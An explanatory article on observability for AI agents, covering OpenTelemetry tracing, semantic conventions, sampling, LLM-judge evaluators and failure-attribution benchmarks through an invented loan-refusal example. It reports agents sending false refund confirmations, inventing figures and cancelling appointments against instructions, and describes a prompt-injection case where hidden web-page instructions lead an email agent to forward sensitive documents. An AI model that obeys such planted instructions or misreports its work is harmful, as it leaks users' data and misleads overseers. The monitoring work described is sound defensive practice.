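# AI observability and security tools as a view into AI-assisted business decisions

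## What observability means for AI-assisted decisions

In software engineering, observability is how well people can work out what a program is doing from the data it emits while it runs. AI observability applies the idea to machine learning systems. Engineers record a system's inputs, steps and outputs in live use and study its behaviour through those records. Companies apply it to systems that help them decide which claims to pay, which suppliers to use, whom to interview and whom to lend money to. Where an employee still signs off on the result, the records mostly cover the machine's contribution to the decision rather than the employee's.

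In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) trace observability to DevOps, an approach to running software projects that was taking shape by 2008 and builds testing and monitoring into development. MLOps later did the same for machine-learning models. Companies have since proposed "LLMOps" and "AgentOps" for language models and agents, but Rao and colleagues caution that the inherited tools cover only a small part of what these newer systems require.

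### An invented loan application

In an invented example, a lender's scoring model puts a loan applicant's risk of default at 18%. The lender's cut-off is 15%, and the model's average across applicants is 8%. An AI agent then reads the applicant's bank statements, a letter from the employer and the lender's lending policy, and recommends refusing the loan. A credit officer accepts the recommendation after 40 seconds.

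The scoring model is a predictive model that takes a fixed list of fields, such as income and existing debt, and returns one number. The same version will normally return the same number for the same fields. Its mistakes are mostly statistical. If it gives a group of applicants an 18% chance of default and only 9% default, the model is badly off, but nobody could show that from a single file. Checking the model requires knowing who defaulted, and Rao and colleagues cite research finding that the correct answers for live cases often arrive late, are expensive to obtain or never arrive. In lending, applicants who are refused never get the chance to repay, so the lender can't check the model's predictions for them.

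An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out steps, such as searching a database or opening a file, to complete a task. Its input has no fixed format. Microsoft's 2026 account of observability for AI systems describes this input as "assembled context": the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, results from other programs and any documents the system has fetched. The output is prose, which can differ between two runs on the same documents. A record of the fields, the model version and the number gives a reviewer much of what they need to examine the scoring model's decision, but a reviewer of the agent's recommendation also needs to know which pages it opened, in what order, and what text its input contained when it produced the recommendation.

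### Logs, metrics, traces and spans

Telemetry is the data that a running system emits about itself. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for producing this data, and its *Observability primer* divides telemetry into logs, metrics and traces.

A log is a timestamped message, such as a note that the agent opened the lending policy at a certain second. A log line may not be tied to a particular request, so logs are hard to follow when the system is processing hundreds of applications at once. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as the share of requests that failed in the last hour. For AI systems, Microsoft adds counts of tokens (the word fragments that language models take in and produce), agent turns and retrieved material. Because metrics summarize the lender's system over a period, they contain no information about a particular applicant.

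A span records one unit of work, with its name, timing and other details. A trace nests the spans from one request under a root span, which covers the request from start to finish. In the loan case, the root span might start when the application arrives and end when the recommendation is finished, with spans beneath it for the scoring model, each document the agent fetched and each call to the language model. A reviewer of a single decision will work mostly from its trace. The trace may well omit the officer's 40 seconds, because the officer spent them in the lender's loan-processing software. That software keeps its own entry, called the decision record, of what the lender decided, who decided it and when.

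According to the primer, observability also helps answer the question "Why is this happening?" That is a fair claim for ordinary software, where a trace leads an engineer to the slow or failing step and the engineer can then read the code behind it. With a language model, a trace leads just as reliably to a single call, but it can't go further, because the model consists of billions of numerical parameters that no engineer can read the way they read code. "Why" now means "what made the model produce this answer?" rather than "which part broke?"

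### Healthy systems, wrong answers

An error code shows only whether a call completed. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a web shop that is up 100% of the time but still unreliable, because clicking on a pair of black shoes does not always put black shoes in the cart.

The gap is wider with agents. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to keep agent systems running, describes an expenses agent that parses a receipt, classifies the expense, checks company policy and submits the claim. Every span completes successfully, but the agent has classified a sightseeing tour as a conference activity, and the company reimburses it. In the survey's other example, a patient asks a scheduling agent to keep an existing appointment until it has confirmed a new one. The agent cancels the appointment first and then finds no free slot, yet every call can return a success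 code.

These examples are illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur, but they call for different kinds of monitoring. In the scheduling case, the trace records the order of the calls, so an automatic rule against cancelling before confirming would catch the fault, provided somebody had thought to write the rule. The expenses agent followed a normal sequence, so only a person or program that compared the receipt with the category would notice the error.

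Monitoring can also miss an attack. Microsoft gives the example of a research agent that fetches a web page containing hidden instructions and passes the text to an email agent, which then forwards sensitive documents to outsiders. Meanwhile, Microsoft writes, "traditional health metrics stay green". The loan agent faces a similar risk because some of what it reads comes from an applicant who wants the loan.

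Microsoft proposes recording content as well as events: the prompts and responses, the origin of each retrieved item and the level of trust the system assigned to it, the programs the agent called and the arguments it passed, and the permissions in force. It also counts evaluation, the scoring of outputs for quality, as part of AI observability. The content lets the lender check whether the agent received all the bank statements and the current version of the policy, rather than just that it fetched some documents and a model replied. But recording it creates a second store of the applicant's bank statements. Participants in NIST's workshops worried about this and asked how to review system logs while preserving privacy.

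### Three questions about one decision

Someone reviewing the refused loan can ask what happened, why the system recommended refusal, and how much the recommendation changed the officer's decision. These questions are easy to confuse, but each needs its own kind of evidence.

Good records can establish what happened, including the documents, the model versions, the 18% figure, the text of the recommendation, and the officer's click.

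To understand why the system recommended refusal, a reviewer needs to know what caused the recommendation. For the score, that means knowing which fields raised this applicant's result above the 8% average to 18%. For the agent, it means knowing which passage in which document changed the recommendation, if any single passage did. The written recommendation will contain reasons, but even good reasons for refusing a loan may not be what produced the refusal. The reviewer could ask, for example, whether a different letter from the employer would have led to a different recommendation. The reviewer can't determine this from the trace of one run, because the trace records only what happened in that run.

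Assessing the officer's part requires a different comparison, between what the officer decided and what the same officer would have decided without the recommendation. An officer who accepted after 40 seconds could have already studied the file and reached the same view, or could have accepted without studying it. The timestamps would be the same either way, so they don't show whether the recommendation changed nothing or settled the decision.

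NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk management framework that is now under revision, makes some of the same distinctions. It assigns "what happened" to transparency, "how" the system reached a decision to explainability, and "why", along with the decision's meaning for the user, to interpretability. The how and the why both concern the system, so both belong to the question of why it recommended refusal. Transparency also covers the officer, since it includes how and when end users made their decisions and who they were. This calls for a record of the officer's decision, which is much less than a measure of how far the system influenced it.

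The research firm Gartner (2026) defines the terms differently from NIST. It uses "explainable AI" for visibility into why a model responded as it did, and "observability" for validating how the response came about. NIST puts "how" under explainability instead, so a lender comparing a product brochure with a standard has to check which definition each one uses.

### What NIST found about monitoring

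Rao and colleagues' report, NIST AI 800-4 (March 2026), lists loose vocabulary among its main findings. The team, at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, began with 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories, partly by comparing its own draft with groupings that three language models generated from the abstracts. In April and May 2025 it held three workshops, one for 33 federal staff, one for 26 outside specialists and one with 157 attendees. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The acknowledgements mention about 200 outside experts and more than ten federal agencies. An appendix gives a total of over 250 participants, although its three attendance figures add up to 216. The team also expanded its literature review to 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025.

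This is organised expert opinion, taken from notes and chat logs because nobody recorded the sessions. It is a good guide to the problems practitioners run into, but it cannot show how common they are among lenders or whether the agent products of 2026 have fixed them.

The report sorts monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The right-hand column applies them to the invented loan.

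| Category | Guiding question | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do applicants scored at 18% default about 18% of the time? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Did every step of the run finish, and how quickly? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Can the officer follow the recommendation and check it? |
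| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Did a submitted document contain hidden instructions? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Did the process follow lending rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Who loses access to credit across thousands of such refusals? |

Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and common terminology are all "nascent". One workshop participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Several of the gaps they list affect the loan. Logging is fragmented across distributed infrastructure, so the lender may have to piece together what happened from the scoring model, the agent and the officer's software. Direct visibility into model properties, including model reasoning, is lacking, which limits any explanation of the decision. They also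 report too little research on feedback between people and AI systems, limited understanding of user behavior, and telemetry that practitioners underuse.

Human factors monitoring looks like the weakest of these. It made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the published literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected it. Their own scheme partly neglects it too. The category covers interactions between people and the system, and one sample remark mentions joint human-AI performance, but the guiding question is about the system's quality and transparency. None of the six guiding questions covers whether the person would have decided differently without the system.

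### Who makes the tools, and what they promise

Suppliers of AI observability come from several kinds of business. Established monitoring companies have extended their products to AI. Datadog's *What Is AI Observability?* covers hand-offs between agents and the relevance of retrieved documents, and Dynatrace sells tracing for agents. Microsoft and Amazon offer observability within their clouds, Fiddler and Arize specialise in AI, and DataRobot includes observability in a platform for running agents. Wang and colleagues compare 17 tools, including the open-source Langfuse and MLflow, the latter of which began in conventional machine learning. According to Gartner, the users are the teams that build and operate AI systems and, increasingly, IT operations staff and the engineers who keep services reliable. DataRobot adds governance teams, and Microsoft adds security teams. Computer Weekly's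 *Why AI is forcing enterprises to rethink observability* reports that engineers at Virgin Atlantic review the airline's AI concierge turn by turn for accuracy, tone and appropriateness. These users do not include people in the credit officer's position.

Many of these companies promise to show why an AI system made a decision. DataRobot tells customers that observability of agents "captures why decisions were made, not just what happened", and gives the example of a regulator asking why a system approved a loan. Fiddler says that span-level traces do not show why an agent made a specific decision, but that its own product lets a company tell a regulator what happened and why. Dynatrace warns that a company cannot fix the root cause of a problem if it cannot trace why an agent made a decision. These companies have a commercial interest in their claims, which need separate evidence.

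Two Amazon speakers, Jain and Agrawal (2026), make the most specific version of the promise in their conference slides, *Why Are Your AI's Decisions Hard to Explain?* They concede that traces, metrics and logs do not show why an agent chose one option over another. They propose attaching the model's reasoning text, which it writes before its answer, to the relevant span, and they describe the result as a debugger that "explains why". But reasoning text is one more output of the same model. Storing it gives the lender a record of what the model wrote, but does not show whether those words describe what caused the recommendation, and the slides include no test of that.

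In their own success story, too, the useful clue was reportedly a recorded input. An agent had sent a customer a refund confirmation although no refund had gone out. Jain and Agrawal say it took three minutes to work backwards through the trace and find that the agent had read the wrong customer's record two turns into the run. Similarly, if the loan agent had opened another applicant's bank statements, a list of the documents it fetched would expose the mistake without any reasoning text.

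## How a run is recorded

A program emits spans only if somebody has added code to create them, called instrumentation. Just before the loan agent calls the language model, the instrumentation opens a span and records the time. When the response arrives, the instrumentation adds details such as the model's name and the number of tokens, closes the span and sends it off.

Each span carries its own ID, the ID of the span that started it, and a trace ID shared by every span in the run. Viewing software uses these to rebuild the tree, even if the spans arrive out of order. If the agent asks a separate document service for the bank statements, it has to send the trace ID and its current span ID with the request, usually in a header that follows the W3C Trace Context web standard. If the document service ignores the header, it starts a new trace, and the lender ends up with two unconnected records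 of one run.

*How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), by the database company Greptime, describes this fault in tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside programs and data. The agent produced one trace and the MCP server another, with nothing to link them. In version 1.39, OpenTelemetry added conventions for MCP that place the server's span beneath the agent's. This works only when both the agent and the server pass the identifiers on.

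The spans then go to a collector, a separate program between the lender's applications and its storage. The lender can configure the collector to discard some traces, delete fields or mask account numbers before it forwards the rest. Account numbers masked at the collector have already left the application, so a lender that wants to keep them inside the agent's program has to remove them in the instrumentation. The store indexes what it receives, so a reviewer can search by application number or agent version if the spans include those fields.

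### Where to capture the run

The lender can capture the run at several points, and no single one covers all of it.

| Capture point | What it records of the loan run | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Application code | The application number, the score, the cut-off and any step the developers chose to mark | Steps nobody marked |
| Agent framework | The agent's model calls and tool calls, in order | The scoring model, the lender's own business fields and work done outside the framework |
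| AI gateway | Model and tool calls sent through it, with the caller's identity | Calls that take another route, and steps inside the agent's own program |
| Operating system or network | Connections, timings and errors, even for programs nobody instrumented | The purpose of each call, and often its content |

An agent framework is a library, such as LangGraph or CrewAI, that runs the agent's cycle of model calls and tool calls. Instrumentation written for a framework works for every agent built on it, so starting there usually takes a lender the least work. Greptime shows that a developer can turn on tracing for OpenAI's Python library, which handles the model calls themselves, with one line of code.

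Whoever maintains the instrumentation has to add support for each new framework. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) lists the steps: finding places to attach the code, matching the framework's operations to standard names, testing the result, and updating it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether AI agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the finished code. Until someone adds this support, an agent built on a new framework may run without producing any agent spans.

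An AI gateway, a relay through which a company sends its model calls, avoids much of this effort. According to Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway*, Snowflake's gateway logs every model or tool call that passes through it, and the calling program only has to change the address it uses. The log includes calls from scheduled scripts that nobody instrumented. For tool calls, it also records whose identity the caller used and whether a policy blocked the call. If the agent has its own spans, the gateway's spans appear beneath them, giving the lender a second record of the same call. This is a vendor's description of a product in public preview. The gateway logs only the traffic sent through it, so AI services that staff use without their employer's knowledge are not logged.

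A run can also be recorded at a lower level, in the operating system. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of a tool based on eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel. The tool collects metrics and traces from running applications without changing their source code, starting with request rates, errors, delays and which services depend on which. For the loan, these basic data would show that the agent called the document service and how long it waited. A network sensor without the decryption keys would record even less, because it can detect only the addresses, sizes and timings of encrypted messages.

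### AgentTrace

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that combines several of these methods. Its records are divided into three "surfaces". The operational surface covers the named functions that make up the agent's program. The cognitive surface covers prompts, responses and reasoning text, and the contextual surface covers contact with outside systems such as databases and web services.

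AgentTrace records the operational surface by replacing each public method of the agent with a wrapper. When the agent calls the method, the wrapper assigns the identifiers, logs a "start" event with a summary of the arguments and runs the original method. It then logs either a "complete" event with the duration and a summary of the result, or an "error" event. For outside systems, AgentTrace uses OpenTelemetry's tools to modify common Python libraries while the program runs, so a database query produces a span without any change to the agent's code.

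Logging the start separately helps when a run crashes. OpenTelemetry normally exports a span only after it ends, so a crash in the middle of a step can leave no span for that step. In AgentTrace, a "start" event with nothing after it would show where the run stopped.

AgentTrace records reasoning on its cognitive surface only if the model's response marks it as a separate segment. It logs that segment and returns the answer without it. Responses without marks pass through unchanged. Removing the segment changes what the agent receives, although AlSayyad and colleagues call the package non-intrusive. If a later step would have read that reasoning, the run with logging could differ from the run without it.

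The paper contains a design, pseudocode for the wrapper and a diagram of the system, but no experiment. AlSayyad and colleagues claim minimal overhead, pointing out that a successful call typically produces two events and that export happens in batches, but they give no timings. They also say the traces enable "reliable failure attribution", but they didn't test whether the traces helped anyone find faults faster or more accurately. The paper supports the claim that one package can gather all these records under a shared trace ID, but gives no evidence that this would help a lender understand its agent's recommendations.

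### The OpenTelemetry conventions

Two products can exchange spans but interpret their contents differently. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, distinguishes moving telemetry between systems from giving its fields a common meaning. OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions address the meaning by specifying names for operations and fields. An OpenTelemetry group began work on conventions for generative AI in April 2024.

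OpenTelemetry's conventions define a type of span for each main kind of step. A model call usually appears as `chat` followed by the model's name, the agent's whole task as `invoke_agent`, a tool call as `execute_tool`, and a document search as `retrieval`. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also gives a requirement level for each field of a model call.

| Field | What it records | Requirement |
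|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The kind of operation | Required |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | The provider, as far as the instrumentation can tell | Required |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | The model the program asked for | Required if available |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | The model that answered | Recommended |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Tokens in and out | Recommended |
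| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The conversation or session the call belongs to | Required if available |
| `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | The text sent and returned | Opt-in |

The requested and responding models can differ. A program may request a general name such as `gpt-4o` and get an answer from a dated version of it. The dated name is more useful to a reviewer, but the conventions only recommend recording it, so a span can follow the conventions and still omit exactly which model answered. OpenTelemetry warns that the provider named on the span may not be the actual one, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models.

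Tool spans carry the tool's name in `gen_ai.tool.name`, and since version 1.41 the span's name must also include it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds fields for the agent's name, its version and the data source it uses.

Instrumentation records the text of prompts and responses only if a company turns this on, and OpenTelemetry warns that the text is likely to contain personal information. According to Greptime, the text can be kept on the span itself, where size limits apply and anyone with access to the traces can read it, or in separate storage, with a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for live systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, because the company can then set different access rules and deletion dates for the text. Greptime believes most teams end up using separate storage, though it gives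 no figures. The same caution applies to the arguments and results of tool calls.

These names may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* listed the conventions' status as "Development" before the project moved them to their own repository. Wang dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository also had "Development" status, with no official release as of 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, the notice that replaced the old page, confirms the move but mentions neither a date nor a release. Fngi (2026) still described the conventions as in development on 8 October, in a practitioner's post in Chinese titled *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*.

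Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, but OpenTelemetry tells makers of older instrumentation to keep sending the old format unless the user chooses the new one. A lender with two agents could therefore receive both formats. Fngi points out that a dashboard that filters on one name may then omit part of the data without an error message. Products also follow different versions. IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb* reports that the observability company Honeycomb built its agent features on version 1.40.0, which predates the rule about tool names.

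### The loan run as a trace

Under these conventions, the trace of the invented loan might contain the eight spans below. The listing omits the `gen_ai.` prefix from the standard fields. The lender added the fields that begin with `loan.`.

```
trace_id = 7c1e90d4...

assess_application                      11.8 s
│    loan.application_id=A-20719
├─ score_applicant                       0.1 s
│    loan.score=0.18  loan.cutoff=0.15  loan.score_model=4.2
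└─ invoke_agent loan-reviewer           11.5 s
   │ agent.version=3.1.0  conversation.id=conv_5521
   ├─ chat example-model                 2.1 s
   │    usage.input_tokens=1840  usage.output_tokens=96
   │    response.finish_reasons=[tool_calls]
   ├─ execute_tool get_bank_statements   0.9 s
   │    tool.name=get_bank_statements
   ├─ execute_tool get_employer_letter   0.3 s
   │    tool.name=get_employer_letter
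   ├─ retrieval lending-policy           0.4 s
   │    data_source.id=lending-policy
   └─ chat example-model                 7.6 s
        request.model=example-model
        response.model=example-model-2026-06-01
        usage.input_tokens=20760  usage.output_tokens=412
        response.finish_reasons=[stop]
```

A reviewer can see from this record that the first model call ended with a request for tools, the agent then fetched the documents, and the second call ended normally. If the last field had been `length` instead of `stop`, the recommendation would have reached a length limit and might be missing its final sentences.

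The input also grew by almost 19,000 tokens between the two model calls, which is consistent with the agent adding the documents to the prompt. The token count is only a rough guide to how much text the model processed, because some providers report billed tokens separately from used tokens. In those cases, Greptime notes, instrumentation should record the billed figure.

The trace doesn't show that the agent recommended refusal, because the recommendation is text and the lender in this example has left text recording off. For the same reason, the trace doesn't show whether the prompt included the 18% score. The scoring model ran before the agent, but the agent may not have received the result. A default installation can therefore record that every step ran but omit the recommendation and most of what it was based on.

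### What can go missing

Storing every trace is expensive, so companies often keep only a sample. A random 10% is enough to estimate how long the agent usually takes. But if the refused applicant complains, there is a 90% chance that the lender has discarded the trace of that application. If the scoring service and the agent service each keep 10% but sample independently, both parts of a run will survive only about 1% of the time.

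The lender might prefer to keep every refusal, but when a sampler decides at the start of a run, the outcome isn't available yet. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, instrumentation should supply the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port early enough for the sampler to use them, but none of these fields indicates the outcome. The collector can instead hold all the spans until the run finishes and then decide. This takes more memory, and it works only if the lender has put the recommendation in a field that the collector can check.

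Redaction can remove the evidence of a mistake along with the private data. Suppose the agent misread a monthly income of 3,200 as 2,300. If the collector masks every amount, the reviewer can't find the error by comparing the bank statement with the recommendation. A narrower rule could hide names and account numbers but leave the amounts. Giving each account number its own placeholder, used wherever that number occurs, would also let the reviewer see whether two statements came from the same account. Truncating messages, which OpenTelemetry allows instrumentation to do, can also remove evidence. If only the first few thousand characters are kept, the record would omit a hidden instruction near the end of the employer's letter, even though the model had read it.

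A missing conversation identifier matters when one case spans several runs. The agent might read the bank statements and ask for the employer's letter on Monday, then recommend refusal on Thursday after the letter arrives, with the two runs recorded in separate traces. If Thursday's run relied on Monday's summary of the statements, a reviewer who finds only the later trace won't know where the summary came from. OpenTelemetry expects instrumentation to fill in the identifier when it is readily available, for instance when the framework manages the conversation history. If the lender's own software manages the history, its developers have to add the identifier.

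Missing version information is easy to overlook until someone edits a file. The example trace shows that the agent retrieved `lending-policy`, but not which version. If the lender has since lowered the maximum debt-to-income ratio from 40% to 35%, a reviewer who opens the current policy may find the refusal correct even though the policy in force at the time would have allowed the loan. The agent's instructions raise the same problem. The agent version covers them only if the lender changes the version number whenever it changes the wording, and as of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's fields for model calls included none for a prompt version. The lender can add its own fields for the prompt and policy versions, ideally with a hash of each file, which is a short code computed from the contents that changes if the text changes.

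A later reviewer cannot determine the model version from the requested name alone. If the provider has since pointed `example-model` to a newer version, only the responding model's name identifies the version that handled the application. Some gaps in the record are outside the lender's control, such as reasoning text that a provider does not return.

### Joining the trace to the decision

Even a complete trace ends with the recommendation. The officer's decision is recorded in the loan-processing software, and linking the two records requires a shared identifier. OpenTelemetry's fields for model calls do not include an identifier for a business decision, so the lender has to build the link.

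In the simplest design, the agent service returns the trace ID together with its recommendation. The loan software saves the ID when it displays the recommendation, then adds the officer's decision to the same entry:

| Decision record field | Value |
|---|---|
| Application | A-20719 |
| Recommendation | Refuse |
| Trace ID | 7c1e90d4... |
| Displayed at | 10:14:07 |
| Decision | Refuse |
| Decided by | Officer 312 |
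| Decided at | 10:14:47 |

The root span includes the application number, so a reviewer handling a complaint can find the trace behind a decision. If an engineer finds that version 3.1.0 of the agent misread bank statements, they can also use the traces to list the affected applicants.

The decision record needs the trace ID of the recommendation that the officer had on screen, as well as the application number. The lender may have run the agent again after a technical failure, or after the applicant sent a corrected document, and each run has its own trace. If the first run recommended approval and the second refusal, a search by application number returns both. Matching by time would be unreliable in a system that handles hundreds of applications at once.

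The link lets the lender compare recommendations with what happened later. It could check how often officers reversed the agent's recommendations under each edition of the policy, or which agent version handled the approved loans that went into default. Those defaults may appear in another system months or years after the run, so the lender has to keep the identifiers at least that long. It also has to exempt these runs from sampling, because otherwise the collector may discard a trace whose ID is still in the decision record.

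## How outputs are checked and faults located

A lender with thousands of traces can't read them all, so observability products score recorded runs automatically and people review a small share. In Microsoft's Foundry, automatic checks of outputs, called evaluators, score a sample of live traffic, and the software alerts the team when results fall below a set threshold (ravimodi, 2026, *Observability in Generative AI*).

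The simplest evaluators are fixed rules written in code. A rule can check that the recommendation is either "approve" or "refuse", or that the bank statements cover three months. Rules take little compute and give the same result every time. Other evaluators compare the output with a reference answer. This works in tests before launch, but not for live loan applications, which have no reference answer.

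A groundedness check compares the output with the documents the agent retrieved to find unsupported statements. This check usually relies on a language model, often called a judge, which can also score qualities that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether the agent followed its instructions. Human reviewers then read a sample of runs to find mistakes and check the automatic scores.

### One evaluator, from instructions to dashboard

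Suppose the loan agent writes: "Monthly income is 2,300 and debt repayments are 920, or 40% of income. The policy limit is 35%. Refuse." The bank statements show an income of 3,200. The lender has turned on text recording, so the trace includes both the recommendation and the documents, which the judge needs to make a comparison.

The evaluator starts with written instructions. *DeReAct* (2026), a paper on making agents more reliable, includes a prompt for judging whether an agent's final answer follows from information in the recorded run. The judge must answer "false" if the answer is invented or contains unsupported claims, and it isn't given the correct answer. In the lender's version, the judge might look for a passage supporting each statement, then give a 5 if every statement has support, a 3 if only a minor detail lacks it, and a 1 if a main reason for the recommendation lacks it.

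| Statement | What the documents show | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income is 2,300 | 3,200 | No |
| Repayments are 920 | 920 | Yes |
| Repayments are 40% of income | 920 out of 3,200, or about 29% | No |
| The policy limit is 35% | 35% | Yes |

The judge gives a score of 1 and writes a short explanation. According to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026), the vendor Deepchecks passes a span on a check if its score reaches a threshold. If the lender sets the threshold at 4, this recommendation fails. If 120 of the 1,000 recommendations scored in a week fail, the dashboard shows a failure rate of 12%, and an alert set at 10% goes off.

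A recommendation can pass as grounded even when its sources are false, for example if it repeats figures from bank statements that the applicant forged. The evaluator also scores the run afterwards, whereas a guardrail can block an output before anyone receives it.

A product's verdict on a run also depends on how it combines its checks. In the Deepchecks framework, one failing span fails the whole trace by default. If eight checks each wrongly fail 5% of good spans, independently of one another, about 34% of flawless runs will fail. Madvil and colleagues acknowledge that a trivial formatting fault can count against a run even if it didn't affect the conclusion. Their framework also allows other rules, such as failing a run only when a certain proportion of its spans fail.

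### Correcting the failure rate

The 12% on the dashboard is the share of recommendations that the evaluator flagged, not the share that were actually ungrounded. To estimate the true rate, the lender needs the evaluator's sensitivity (the share of ungrounded recommendations it flags) and specificity (the share of grounded recommendations it passes). Loan specialists can measure both by checking a random sample of recommendations without seeing the evaluator's verdicts.

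The flagged outputs consist of bad ones that the evaluator caught and good ones that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 12% flagged, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the estimate is 0.07 / 0.75, or 9.3%. Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, for imperfect medical tests.

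That means about 93 of 1,000 recommendations are bad. The evaluator catches about 75 of them and misses 19. It also flags about 45 good ones, so more than a third of its 120 flags are false alarms. The formula corrects the total, but the lender can't use it to identify which flags are wrong.

When bad outputs are uncommon, the estimate of their true rate depends heavily on the evaluator's specificity. If the specialists found 200 good recommendations in their sample and the evaluator had passed 190 of them, sampling error alone would mean the specificity could be anywhere from about 0.92 to 0.98, and the estimated true rate anywhere from 5.6% to 12.8%. At a specificity of 0.88, the estimate would be zero, because false alarms could account for every flag.

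The correction also assumes that the judge model is as accurate on live cases as it was on the sample. This may no longer hold if the lender changes the judge model or starts accepting scanned statements. If the judge model makes more mistakes on statements in a second language, a single correction for all applicants will give the wrong rate for those who submit such statements.

### How well judges agree with people

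A sensitivity of 0.80 would be very high for a judge that has to find every fault in a long run. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to list the faulty spans in 1,000 runs by research agents. On average, it found 34% of the labelled faults in the easier runs and 23% in the harder ones, where only about half of the spans it flagged were faulty. Checking one short recommendation against three or four documents should be easier, but the lender has to measure the judge's performance on its own cases.

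A model's overall scores for agent runs can follow people's scores fairly closely even if the model is poor at finding what went wrong. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores with those of human annotators. On information-retrieval tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.13 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.74 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly identified both the place and the type of fewer than 5% of the errors in those runs.

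The judge's written explanation can be wrong even when its score is reasonable. Madvil and colleagues give a full example in which an agent invented two figures it was supposed to find in a YouTube video. The judge gave the final answer 2 out of 5, but its explanation described the figures as correct. A reviewer who read only the explanation would have approved the answer.

Deshpande and colleagues cite earlier research showing that judges can pass on biases and become less reliable on long inputs. In their own tests, models located errors less accurately as traces grew longer. Judges may also favor long answers or text written by a model from their own family. The lender can test for a bias toward length by adding sentences with no new facts to a recommendation and checking whether the score rises.

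Comparing several judges is a weaker test. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to score models' explanations of failures, then repeated the scoring with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three judges ranked the models in much the same order. The ranking is therefore less likely to reflect one judge's bias, but all three could share a bias, so the lender still needs labels from its own specialists.

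### Finding the faulty step

After a bad result is found, an engineer wants to know which step caused it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this problem, Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three specialists used the logs to label the "decisive error" in each run, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. They spent about 84 hours in total and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first-round labels.

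Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the error in a log. The model could read the whole log at once, go through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half contained the mistake. With GPT-4o, reading the whole log was best for identifying the responsible agent, at 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step was best for identifying the exact step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. On the shorter runs, reading the whole log found the step less often than random guessing would have. On the longest runs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero for all three methods.

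The results were more useful in aggregate. Across the runs of one system, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A lender could use such counts to decide which component to repair first, even if it couldn't rely on the answer for a particular applicant.

Patronus AI's TRAIL benchmark contains 148 traces from information-retrieval and software-repair tasks, with 841 labelled errors. A judge model has to find and classify every error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type right for 18% of errors in the retrieval traces and 5% in the software traces. Three of the eight models couldn't process the software traces, which exceeded their input limits.

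### How far accuracy has moved

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on Who&When. The table compares the newer models' results with GPT-4o's step-by-step results from 2025 and does the same for TRAIL.

| Test | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, short runs: exact step | 15–26% | 43–52% |
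| Who&When, long runs: exact step | 7–9% | 25–39% |
| TRAIL, retrieval: place and type | 18% | 15% with GPT-5.4 alone, 62% in the Deepchecks framework |
| TRAIL, software: place and type | 5% | 1% with GPT-5.4 alone, 64% in the Deepchecks framework |

Accuracy on Who&When has improved greatly, but the best models still miss about half of the errors in short runs and most of those in long ones. The comparison is rough because Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so a single long run changes the result by almost four points.

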